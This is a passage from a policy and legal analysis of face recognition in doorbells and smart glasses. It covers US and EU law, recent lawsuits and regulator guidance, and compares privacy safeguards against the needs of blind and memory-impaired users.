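Colorado's rules, in force since July 2025, avoid some of the argument in Zellmer's case because they define a biometric identifier as data that *can* be processed to identify someone uniquely. Maryland's law is stricter still. On a literal reading, it bars Amazon from storing a visitor's face template even if he agrees, because he hasn't requested the owner's face recognition. Amazon might reply that it only processes the data for the householder, or that an unnamed template isn't biometric data.

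Amazon evidently treats these laws differently from those of Illinois and Texas. Enforcement may be the reason, since Illinois has thousands of potential plaintiffs and Texas has already collected nearly $2.8 billion from two companies. EFF argues that collecting biometric data poses "huge legal risk" for Ring in any state that requires opt-in consent. Amazon also excludes Portland, Oregon, whose ordinance restricts private businesses' use of face recognition in places open to the public, not in people's homes.

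Withdrawing the feature protects a visitor in Chicago better than any damages award, because the camera never makes a template of her face. But a blind householder there can't have Ring announce her visitors by name. The visitor also loses the protection when she travels. If her brother's doorbell in Indianapolis enrols her, she would probably struggle to sue under BIPA, since courts have generally required the relevant conduct to have happened mainly in Illinois.

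### Suing Amazon and Google without BIPA

Charles Sigwalt lives in Virginia, whose general privacy law requires consent for biometric data but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. In *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), filed on 1 June in a federal court in Washington state, he says Familiar Faces collected his face data when he visited friends and relatives. He believes Ring still has his template. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature collected, with a separate group for Virginians.

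Sigwalt has no biometric law to sue under, so he relies on older, broader laws. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* lists claims under Virginia's consumer protection, appropriation and computer crime laws, as well as intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment. Intrusion upon seclusion means deliberately prying into someone's private affairs in a highly offensive way. Virginia's courts have generally not recognised this claim, and a visitor would find it difficult to show seclusion on a porch. Unjust enrichment avoids these problems because it depends on what Ring gained, though Sigwalt would have to show that his face was worth something to the company.

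His complaint also notes that Ring doesn't offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, which he says proves that it "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws". The exclusions show that Amazon takes those laws seriously, but not that it could run the feature lawfully there. If anything, they suggest that Amazon found no practical way to get visitors' consent.

Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case. According to Kimery, one of their two grounds is that the plaintiffs haven't shown that the software processed their own faces. A guest could show this more easily than a courier, because the friend he visited can open the app and show him his profile.

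The other, stronger ground is that plaintiffs can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers didn't authorise. Virginia's legislature considered biometric data and chose not to let individuals sue under its privacy law. Sigwalt can answer that a data protection statute doesn't abolish older rights against fraud or misuse unless the legislature says so. Even if the judge accepts that answer, he may lose because those older rights may not cover a face scan. No ruling on the motion had made the news by early December 2026.

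*In re Nest Privacy Litigation*, a case against Google, is in a federal court in California. According to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*, Virginia residents allege that Nest cameras and doorbells scan passers-by and store their faceprints without consent. Like Sigwalt, they face the difficulty of proving which camera scanned them. Google could also say that its newer cameras store face data on the device, much as Samsung could say that it didn't have its customers' templates. That defence would be much weaker for the older models, which send face data to the cloud.

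## When do European rules cover a face library kept at home?

In the United States, Chris's rights depend on which state his friend lives in. EU countries share one law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), and Britain kept nearly the same text when it left the EU. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so Chris wouldn't have to show that a template records "face geometry", as he would in Illinois.

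The GDPR doesn't apply to what a private person does in a "purely personal or household activity", a rule that lawyers call the *household exemption*. The exemption usually covers someone with a photo album and sometimes covers someone with a doorbell camera, but it doesn't cover a company that stores a face library for them.

### When a picture becomes biometric data

A photograph of Chris is personal data, but the GDPR treats it as biometric data only when somebody processes it with a technique that can uniquely identify him, such as making a face template. Article 9 forbids using biometric data to uniquely identify people, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

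The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* in 2020. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a shop camera that only guesses customers' age and sex, because the shop isn't trying to single anybody out. A system that notices when the same customer comes back is covered from the start, even if the shop never learns a name. Ring's New Faces tab does much the same with visitors at a front door, so a claim that unnamed templates identify nobody would be harder to defend in Europe than it was in Zellmer's case.

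A householder or company can process ordinary personal data, including video, for a legitimate interest such as preventing burglary, if the other person's rights don't outweigh it. A legitimate interest isn't enough for biometric data, which has its own exceptions. One covers data that people have plainly made public themselves, but the EDPB says that walking into a camera's range doesn't count. Another covers protecting someone's vital interests, but only if the person whose data is used can't consent. The public interest exception must be based on a law, and the exception for legal claims won't cover a routine visit.

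That leaves explicit consent. Whoever relies on it must be able to prove it, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Under the GDPR, consent is also less likely to be valid if a contract required it for processing the contract didn't need. A family that made face recognition a condition of a carer's job would therefore have a weak case that she had validly consented, whereas in Illinois her signature would count as consent.

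### The other guests in the hotel

The EDPB applies this even to people a system isn't looking for. The hotel described earlier needs explicit consent from every guest it scans, not just from the VIPs it wants to recognise. In the EDPB's example of a shop, passers-by must also consent, even if the shop deletes their templates "within the shortest possible period". By the same reasoning, Facebook would have needed Zellmer's explicit consent to create even a transient template of Zellmer's face.

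The guidelines also describe systems that would comply. A concert hall can have one entrance with face recognition and another without, provided that the cameras at the first can't scan people using the second. An office can let staff in by face recognition if each person starts the scan, for instance by pressing a button, and can use a badge instead. Home cameras, by contrast, start scanning before the visitor has pressed anything.

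DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, argued in its *Response to EDPB consultation on video devices* (2019) that regulators could apply the rules more simply and stay closer to the letter of the law. The wording of Article 9 gives this some support. It covers processing "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, and a hotel that scans faces to spot VIPs isn't trying to identify its other guests, only to check that they aren't VIPs. The EDPB answers that the system as a whole exists to identify people and can't do so without scanning everybody.

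The EDPB's reading is convincing for a doorbell that stores strangers' templates for 30 days, since the point of keeping them is to recognise those people again. It is stricter than it needs to be for a guest's template that is deleted immediately, which does the guest very little harm. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the regulators who wrote them also enforce the law.

### A parish web page and a broken window

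Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice set the limits of the household exemption. Both applied the GDPR's predecessor, which had the same exemption.

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for confirmation in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues. The pages described their jobs and hobbies and mentioned that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working part-time. Sweden fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003). The Court held that the pages weren't a purely personal activity, even though she had used her own computer and had no commercial purpose, because an unlimited number of people could read them.

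The second case concerned a camera that František Ryneš put under the eaves of his house after attackers had repeatedly broken his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. Within two days somebody shot out another window with a catapult, and the recording led police to two suspects. One of them asked the Czech privacy regulator whether the camera was legal. The regulator fined Ryneš for filming people without telling them or getting their consent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014).

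The Court held that a camera covering a public space "even partially" is directed outwards from the owner's private setting, so the exemption doesn't apply. The judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, doesn't make such cameras illegal, and national courts can weigh the owner's interest in protecting his family. The Court also confirmed that a private address book stays exempt even though it contains other people's details.

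A camera that films only private ground may still be exempt. The EDPB's clearest example is a fenced garden that only the owner and his family regularly enter. In less clear cases, regulators consider whether the owner has a personal relationship with the people filmed, whether the scale looks professional, and how badly the filming could affect them. Under these factors, a householder who recognises her friends is more likely to be exempt than one who keeps a file on couriers.

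### The doorbell in Thame

The best-known case about a Ring doorbell is the English case *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021). Mary Fairhurst sued her neighbour Jon Woodard over several cameras around his house in Thame, Oxfordshire. The cameras sent video and sound to Amazon's cloud, which deleted the recordings after 30 days. Judge Melissa Clarke, in the County Court at Oxford, found that Woodard had harassed Fairhurst and had lied about what the cameras could do.

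The judge assessed each camera separately under data protection law. The doorbell's video was lawful even though it covered the pavement, because it would usually catch Fairhurst only as she walked past, and Woodard had a legitimate interest in protecting his home. A camera pointing down the driveway at her side gate, garden and parking spaces was unlawful. All the sound recording was unlawful too. In a test, a similar doorbell had picked up a voice about 68 feet away, much farther than Woodard needed to prevent crime.

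The case didn't involve face recognition, and the Gazette, a local newspaper, pointed out that the ruling sets no binding precedent. Woodard justified the doorbell's video by showing a legitimate interest, but that wouldn't have been enough if the doorbell had also made face templates, which are biometric data. He would have needed Fairhurst's explicit consent, which was unlikely because the two neighbours were barely speaking.

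### An album on a phone

Suppose Chris's friend has a photo app that groups faces, and the face templates never leave her phone. The templates are biometric data because the app uses them to identify him. But she keeps the album for herself, as she might keep an address book, so the household exemption almost certainly covers her. She would lose the exemption if she published the labelled album on an open website, as Lindqvist did with her colleagues' details, or used the album for work as a wedding photographer.

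Recital 18 of the GDPR, an explanatory note at the start of the law, says the exemption doesn't extend to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for household activities. A *controller* decides why and how to process the data, and a *processor* handles it on a controller's behalf. The app's maker has duties only if it is one or the other, and a company that never receives the templates can argue that it is neither. One could reply that the maker decided how the app groups faces. The case that the maker has duties is stronger if the phone copies the templates to the maker's servers, even encrypted, because storage counts as processing.

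In practice, Chris has no legal claim against his friend and an uncertain one against the company. That seems reasonable for an album that stays private.

### A cloud doorbell facing a pavement

Now suppose the friend has a doorbell with face recognition that films the pavement, and the company's servers make and store the templates.

1. The system makes templates to tell people apart and recognise them later, so Article 9 applies to named and unnamed faces alike.
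2. The camera covers a public space, so under the Ryneš ruling the friend isn't exempt. Since she chose to install it and turn recognition on, she is a controller.
3. She can probably justify ordinary video of her doorstep by her interest in security. She can't justify the templates that way.
4. She therefore needs explicit consent from everyone whose face the software scans. Chris can give it. A stranger walking past can't, because the scan comes before anyone could ask.
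5. The company processes the templates on its own servers, so it has duties too.

The second step is the weakest. The EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a summary of its guidelines published in April, refers to home cameras "involving constant recording", and Ryneš's camera recorded constantly. Many doorbells record only when something moves. Woodard's did too, but he didn't dispute that he was a controller, so the Thame case doesn't settle the point. A householder could also turn the camera or mask part of the picture so that it shows only her own path.

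Even if that made her exempt, the rules would still apply to the company. With Ring, for example, Amazon decides that the software will store strangers' faces, and for how long. That looks like a controller's decision, though the company might say that it is only her processor and that getting consent is up to her. In its 2026 guidance on smart glasses, the EDPB said that manufacturers and service providers that are controllers can't leave their obligations to users, including the duty to tell other people about the processing. The same reasoning should apply to a doorbell.

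These steps give the following results for some other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does the GDPR bind the owner? | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos with Face Groups, kept private | Almost certainly not | Yes, since Google stores the face models |
| Indoor camera that keeps faces in its own memory | Probably not for family and guests, less clear for a paid carer | Uncertain, if the company never receives the faces |
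| Cloud doorbell that films only a private garden | Probably not for friends, less clear for couriers | Yes |
| Cloud doorbell on a shop | Yes | Yes |

### Asking to see, object and erase

Chris can ask a controller whether it holds data about him, and it must reply within a month. If it can't tell which data are his, it may say so. It doesn't have to collect more information just to find him, but it shouldn't refuse details he offers. For a shopping centre with 30,000 visitors a day, the EDPB expects someone to give the time of their visit to within about an hour. Chris could meet that standard by giving Amazon the address and the time of his visit, but he probably couldn't insist on a search of every library.

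People can object to processing that rests on a legitimate interest, such as ordinary doorbell video, and the owner can then continue only for compelling reasons. Chris has a simpler argument against a template. The controller has to erase it if he never consented, because the processing was then unlawful, or if he consented and later changed his mind. The law gives special consideration to people who agreed as children, which would help the girl whose parents enrolled her at six, at least against the company.

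None of these rights works against an owner who is exempt.

People filmed by home cameras have used data protection law, as the suspect in the Ryneš case and Fairhurst did. Both had unusual reasons to investigate a camera, since he was facing prosecution and she had fallen out badly with her neighbour. Both cases were about recordings rather than face templates, and there seems to be no published European ruling in which a visitor got a template removed from a household's face library.

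The main reason is probably that people don't know they have been filmed or recognised. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs the German campaign group HateAid, says the first hurdle is knowing you were filmed at all (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). In a HateAid study, 61% of adults didn't correctly recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. Doorbells have no light to show visitors that they have been recognised.

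### Where things stood in December 2026

Regulators have concentrated on smart glasses. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, warns that combining them with face recognition "poses a high risk" to people's rights in public spaces, but doesn't say outright that the combination is illegal. A wearer who shares a video only with a friend or relative is exempt, but loses the exemption by posting it publicly. A company whose AI analyses a picture from the glasses to answer the wearer's question is likely to be a controller.

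Each German state has its own data protection regulator. Hamburg's sees hardly any legal basis for everyday use of Meta's smart glasses in public unless Meta improves their design and default settings, according to *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026). He also thinks that wearers lose the household exemption if they film uninvolved people or let Meta train AI on the footage. The claim about AI training is easy to accept, because the footage then leaves the wearer's private circle. The claim about filming uninvolved people is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's guidelines, which exempt a tourist who films his holiday and shows the video to friends, because holiday videos usually include strangers.

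On 19 November the Dutch regulator, after examining six models, advised people to hold off buying AI camera glasses for general use. A week later Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, and they expect a ruling by 24 December. Soares also reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position, partly because of face recognition. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, agreed that safeguards are needed but said she was confident in the existing rules.

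The German industry association Bitkom prefers better information and product design to a ban. Its *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) includes a Bitkom survey of Germans aged 16 and over. In the survey, 43% had used smart glasses or would like to, and 76% didn't want other people's glasses to record them, so some people must be in both groups.

The EU is also revising the GDPR. In October the member states agreed a position that would recognise legitimate interest as a basis for training AI. They dropped the Commission's proposal to give people an unconditional right to object, so a company could sometimes keep using a person's data despite an objection. This would matter to Chris if a friend's photograph of him ended up in a training set.

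The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would also add an exception for biometric data. It would let a company confirm somebody's identity if that person alone controls the data or the means of verification. This would cover unlocking a phone with one's own face, but not a doorbell that recognises Chris, because he controls neither the camera nor the template.

Europeans can already use some of these features. Apple groups faces on phones sold across the EU, while Google says Face Groups isn't available everywhere. Ring has brought Familiar Faces to the United Kingdom but hasn't announced it for the EU. The law can't fully explain that difference, since Britain's rules on biometric data are nearly the same as the EU's.

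## What would protect non-users and keep the feature for people who need it?

Where Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces, visitors gain protection, but blind householders go without a feature that could tell them who is at the door. A sighted owner can check her phone instead. Some people who see well may also need help recognising others. People with prosopagnosia can't reliably tell faces apart, so they may not recognise a colleague, or even a sister, until she speaks. Someone with dementia may be unable to remember his grandson's name.

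### What the people who need it want

Researchers have built many aids for blind people without asking what they want. In *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, Gamage, Do and colleagues (2025) counted 646 studies of AI aids from a two-and-a-half-year period. They then asked 24 blind and low-vision people for their top five uses, because almost nobody had checked whether the research matched what users wanted.

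The companies' own examples of how people benefit mostly don't involve faces. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are "Changing the Game" for Disabled People* (2026) describes a veteran who lost his sight in Iraq and uses the glasses to get through airports and read menus. It also mentions greater confidence in daily routines for people with memory loss. In CBS News's *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*, a legally blind runner and climber said the glasses made her life easier and left her less tired. She could keep those benefits even if Meta never released face recognition.

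Some aids for blind people name faces. Envision Glasses can recognise people familiar to the user, according to Pratt Institute's *Assistive Technology* (2026). In Microsoft's phone app Seeing AI, the user photographs a friend's face a few times and adds a name. A blind user will often need the friend to stand still and say whether the phone is pointing the right way, so the friend normally knows they are being added. This is much closer to consent than Ring's New Faces tab, though it isn't formal consent.

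Fairness is a strong argument for letting blind people use face recognition to identify people they already know, since sighted people can see which friend has walked into the room. The argument doesn't cover strangers, because sighted people can't tell the name of a stranger on a train by looking.

Blind people are bystanders too, and *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a survey of navigation aids, notes that they can't see a recording device to avoid it. In interviews for *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), visually impaired people felt that sighted people didn't respect their privacy, but also empathized strongly with disabled people who use cameras. The 21 participants in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) connected visual privacy with autonomy, trust and accountability to others, as well as with limiting what they disclosed.

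A blind user is also worse off if other people distrust the device. *From White Canes to Edge AI* describes a study that paired blind people wearing a prototype with sighted passers-by, who became more reserved once they learned what the prototype could infer about them.

### Three questions for each safeguard

A good safeguard should stop people from being enrolled without their agreement and keep outsiders from accessing the stored faces without overburdening the user, but few do all three.

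| Safeguard | Does it stop enrolment without agreement? | Does it limit outside access? | What does it cost the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing and storage on the device | No | Yes, mainly for the company | Little |
| Recognising only people who accepted | Yes | Partly, since fewer people are on file | Asking each person |
| Discarding strangers' templates at once | For strangers, yes | Yes, for strangers | The list of new faces |
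| Short expiry | No | Partly, since old profiles disappear | Enrolling people again |
| A sign or light | No | No | Some unwanted attention |
| Switching the feature off by region | Yes, in that region | Yes, in that region | The whole feature there |
| A ban | Yes, in the products it covers | Yes | The whole feature |

### Keeping the faces on the device

Keeping face data on the owner's device protects non-users from the company. Everalbum couldn't have trained a commercial product on face images it never received, and police would have to approach each household instead of sending their demands to one company. Users lose little, because Apple Photos and newer Nest cameras already keep face data this way.

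But Meta's unreleased NameTag feature was also designed to match faces on the wearer's phone. It makes little difference to a woman on a train whether the list that contains her name is on a server or on a stranger's phone.

On-device processing doesn't prevent misuse by the owner either. A controlling husband can read his doorbell's log of his wife's visitors whether or not Amazon can. On-device processing can even leave the visitors with fewer remedies, because a company that doesn't hold the data can't delete it, and European data protection law may exempt the household.

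The promise also covers only data that stays on the device. Fortune (2026) notes that wearers of Meta's glasses may have agreed to let the company review what they share with its AI, but the bystanders in those pictures may not have agreed to anything.

### Asking Chris first

A face library could contain only people who had accepted a request. None of the doorbells described earlier works this way, but one could:

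1. The owner sends Chris a request that names her, lists the cameras and gives an end date.
2. If he accepts, he takes a picture of himself, and the app makes a template from it for her doorbell.
3. The doorbell compares each visitor with the accepted templates and immediately discards the template of anyone who doesn't match.
4. Chris can withdraw from his own phone, which deletes his template from her doorbell.

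The last step would also solve much of the deletion problem. Amazon can't find Chris's profile today without searching for his face, but an accepted request would link the profile to him from the start.

Apple's HomeView already limits recognition to people with their own registered device. A doorbell needs a looser rule because visitors live elsewhere. According to *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026), Meta's proposed feature would have identified either the wearer's connections on Meta's platforms or anyone with a public account there. Even the narrower version would have named people who had never agreed to face recognition, since accepting a friend request on Facebook isn't consent to it.

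An owner could cheat by sending the request to her own second phone and holding up a photograph of Chris. A check for a live person would make that harder. Acceptance also means little if the person can't refuse, as with a live-in carer whose employer sends the request.

Asking each person for consent would be a modest burden for a sighted owner. She would need to send 50 requests to fill Ring's library, and the camera probably wouldn't be able to recognize the mail carrier, who has no reason to accept. The burden might be greater for disabled users. Many blind people are old and so are their friends, some of whom won't have a smartphone. A blind user's device could photograph these friends on the spot and record them saying yes, which is close to what Seeing AI users already do. A relative could help someone with dementia collect the faces he wants to remember.

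Requiring consent for recognition fails a woman who fears her violent ex-husband and wants an alert when he is at the door, because he will never accept her request. The law could make an exception for people who have a court order against the person they want the camera to recognize.

The camera would still scan everyone, so under the EDPB's strict reading this design would remain unlawful for a doorbell that films the pavement. A doorbell could avoid scanning most passers-by by running recognition only after somebody presses the bell, but it would not identify a friend who knocked instead.

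### Strangers and old profiles

Deleting strangers' face templates immediately would help even if the maker changed nothing else, because Ring's New Faces tab would disappear. The owner could still enrol a friend from a photograph without asking him.

Outsiders can't easily check that a company does this on its own servers. Checking is easier when the software runs on a phone, which is how researchers discovered Meta's "pending" folder.

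Expiry dates help only if the clock doesn't restart each time the camera sees the person. Ring's clock does restart for unnamed faces. If the clock started at enrolment instead, every profile would eventually expire. A 13-month limit would suit a brother who visits only at Christmas, and he could renew his profile himself if he had accepted a request to be enrolled. If users had to renew profiles, the task would be hardest for those with memory loss, who might not notice that a name had stopped appearing.

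### A light that few people understand

Meta's main signal to bystanders is a white light on the frame of its glasses. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the company enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, made it blink, and built the glasses to stop capturing if the wearer covers it. People have found ways around this, and Horne mentions modders who physically disable the light.

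The light shows only that the wearer is saving or streaming pictures. On newer models it stays off when the AI uses the camera to answer a question. Meta's plausible reason is that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time. Meta says it protects bystanders in this mode by steps such as removing "key identifiable information". Face recognition is an AI feature, so under this policy the light would presumably stay off, and Meta couldn't remove the identifiable information because the feature needs it.

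A light doesn't stop enrolment, and by the time passers-by notice it, the software may already have a template of their face. Most bystanders in the Chinese survey described earlier didn't think a light was enough. Blind passers-by can't see it, and Aboulafia, who leads work on disability at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, says even sighted people struggle to see it from more than a couple of feet away. A sound would reach blind people, but it would be irritating in a quiet room and draw attention to a blind wearer every time she used her glasses.

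### Letting bystanders signal

*BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes software that ran on an ordinary phone, a Google Pixel 8 Pro. The software finds each face in the live picture and follows it from frame to frame without making a template. If a bystander signals that they don't want to appear, the phone blurs their face before storing or sending the video.

They built three kinds of signal:

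- **A hand swipe.** The bystander moves a hand past their face from left to right to ask for blurring, and back again to cancel. The software compares the movement with the width of the face on the screen, so someone farther away can make a smaller gesture.
- **A flashing light.** The bystander wears a small LED pin that flashes an 18-bit code. The software looks for it only in the area below each face.
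- **A radio tag.** The tag sends its request by Bluetooth. The phone then measures the tag's distance and direction with ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, and works out which face on the screen is nearest to it.

Somebody could try to signal on another person's behalf, for instance to remove the blur from Chris's face. To prevent this, the software uses the face's size on the screen to estimate its distance, and rejects the signal if its source isn't within 10% of that distance.

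The table shows how often the phone responded correctly.

| Signal | 3 metres, indoors | 10 metres, indoors | 10 metres, bright light | Six people moving about | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe | 90% | Doesn't work | Doesn't work | 82.5% | About 0.2 seconds |
| Flashing light | 95% | 85% | 65% | 82% | About 0.65 seconds |
| Radio tag | 95% | 95% | Not tested | 90% | About 2 seconds |

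These are good results for a prototype, though the single-person figures come from only 20 attempts each, so 95% means one failure. The "bright light" was 1,000 lux, which the researchers equate with a sunny day outdoors. Real daylight is usually at least ten times brighter, so the flashing light could do considerably worse on a street. The swipe was the only signal the phone falsely detected, in about 9% of the tests with six people moving. The phone could handle only about eight faces at once.

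BLINDSPOT's bigger weakness is that it shows everyone's face until they object. The radio tag needs two seconds, and at the speed Apple reported for its own network, a phone could make about 500 face templates in that time. Blurring faces afterward works for a video but comes too late to prevent a scan. A maker would have to delay recognition until the phone had checked for objections.

BystandARIA, an earlier system by the same researchers, used only flashing lights. Its accuracy averaged 85% and fell to 80% at 4 metres, the longest distance they tested. BLINDSPOT's light reached 95% at that distance. Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, point out that BystandARIA didn't yet match each signal to a particular face, so in a group the software could detect that somebody objected but not who.

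All these signals leave the work to the person who doesn't want to be recognised. Pins and tags have to be ready in advance, and Wang and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* that wearing a marker may itself reveal something about the person. A delivery company could give its couriers pins, but the pins would do nothing at a door whose camera ignored them. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou acknowledge that there is no common standard yet for cameras to follow. A blind person wouldn't know when to swipe, though a radio tag could signal without her seeing the camera.

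An opt-out list would work only if the camera could recognise the people on it. Cardea, an older system that Al Aaraj and Markopoulou criticise, worked roughly this way and required people to register their faces in a central database. Ring would likewise have to keep Chris's face template to offer a "never recognise Chris" setting.

### Blurring everybody first

SITARA starts from the opposite default. Khawaja, Nabeel and colleagues describe it in *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026). Their prototype, built on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, works in three stages:

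1. The camera blurs every face as it records. It encrypts the original face and a template of it, and stores both with the video.
2. The wearer's phone can replace the blur with an artificial face, so that the video looks more natural.
3. If the wearer wants the real face back, a separate organisation decrypts the template, looks for that person among the people registered with it and asks them. It releases the key only if they agree.

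A bystander who does nothing stays blurred, so the effort falls on the wearer. SITARA's blurring was about as reliable as that of EgoBlur, a tool Meta published for the same job. On the team's own videos, average recall, roughly the share of faces the software finds, was 95% for SITARA and 97% for EgoBlur. Recall fell to 92% with five faces in view, so a few people in a crowd would still be left unblurred.

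Blurring faces and adding artificial ones uses more battery power, and small glasses have little to spare. According to SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, the team's code page, recording a test video took 40 joules without protection, 67 with blurring, and 112 with both blurring and artificial faces. With five people in view, it took 243 joules.

SITARA is meant to protect privacy, but it also makes a template of every passer-by. The templates are encrypted, but the separate organisation can read them and needs a register of faces to compare them with. People would have to trust that organisation roughly as they now have to trust Amazon. The researchers recognise this risk and suggest exploring decentralised designs in future work.

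*See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews with nine wearers and nine bystanders. The bystanders considered the default blurring essential and wanted stronger anonymisation. The wearers appreciated the safeguards but found the blurred videos limiting, and wanted to turn the protection on only where it was relevant. The participants came from one university's circle, so they can't represent the public, but their disagreement matches the one between wearers and bystanders in China.

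A blind woman who wants to recognise her friends could combine the default with accepted requests. Her glasses would name the friends who had agreed and store nothing about anybody else. None of these measures was designed for this use, and asking a distant organisation for a key would take far too long while a friend stood in front of her.

### Switching it off, or banning it

Ring's regional exclusions prevent any enrolment in the places they cover, but a blind householder in Chicago loses the feature along with sighted people who want it only for convenience. A company could instead offer a version in those places that enrols only people who consent, though it would still have to deal with the strangers its cameras scan.

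Many campaigners want Meta to drop face recognition in glasses. On 13 February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add it, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, wrote to the FTC and nine states the same day. According to EPIC (2026), the letters said the feature "must not be allowed to reach the market". The Consumer Federation of America (2026) and others sent Meta a similar demand. In April, 75 organisations told Meta to keep face recognition out of all its wearable devices, in a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026). They warned that stalkers could use it, and that people who oppose abortion could identify everyone who enters a clinic. They wrote that better design, opt-outs and "incremental safeguards" couldn't fix this.

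The argument against face recognition in smart glasses holds for a version that would name anyone with a public account, because nobody could collect the agreement of millions of strangers. It is weaker against glasses that recognise only friends who have accepted, since those glasses could not name a stranger walking into a clinic.

The best argument against such a limit is that it might not last. Meta could loosen it in a routine update, and a determined wearer might bypass it, as a researcher did when he used a cable to add a face to NameTag's database. A ban on the feature wouldn't stop everyone either, since people could still connect camera glasses to a public face search engine, as the Harvard students did. But it would keep face recognition out of a product that sold more than seven million units in 2025.

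The groups also asked Meta to stop opposing laws that would require "explicit user consent" before it collects biometric data. That wording requires agreement from the person using NameTag, but not from the woman on the train, who needs the protection.

Meta says it was only exploring the technology. It removed the code in June, and *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) attributes the removal to the demands of Meta's critics. The company hasn't promised not to bring it back.

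Some disability advocates have criticized Meta's approach. According to the Times, an internal memo proposed introducing the feature first to attendees of a conference for blind people. Aboulafia says this uses accessibility as a "Trojan horse". The American Foundation for the Blind, which she quotes, called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". She also points out that disabled people are more likely than others to suffer stalking and violence from a partner, so they have more to lose if the feature goes wrong. But she acknowledges that some blind people find the glasses, and other tools with face recognition, useful. She objects to making them give up privacy, their own or other people's, when a better design could avoid much of the trade-off.

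Instead of banning face recognition outright, lawmakers could forbid companies to store a person's face template without that person's consent, with exceptions for cases such as recognizing a violent ex-husband. Aids for blind people like Seeing AI could continue with a small change, but Ring would have to give up New Faces, and Meta could not fill a database from public accounts. Campaigners could still object that cameras would briefly scan strangers, and Amazon could object that most couriers would never consent.
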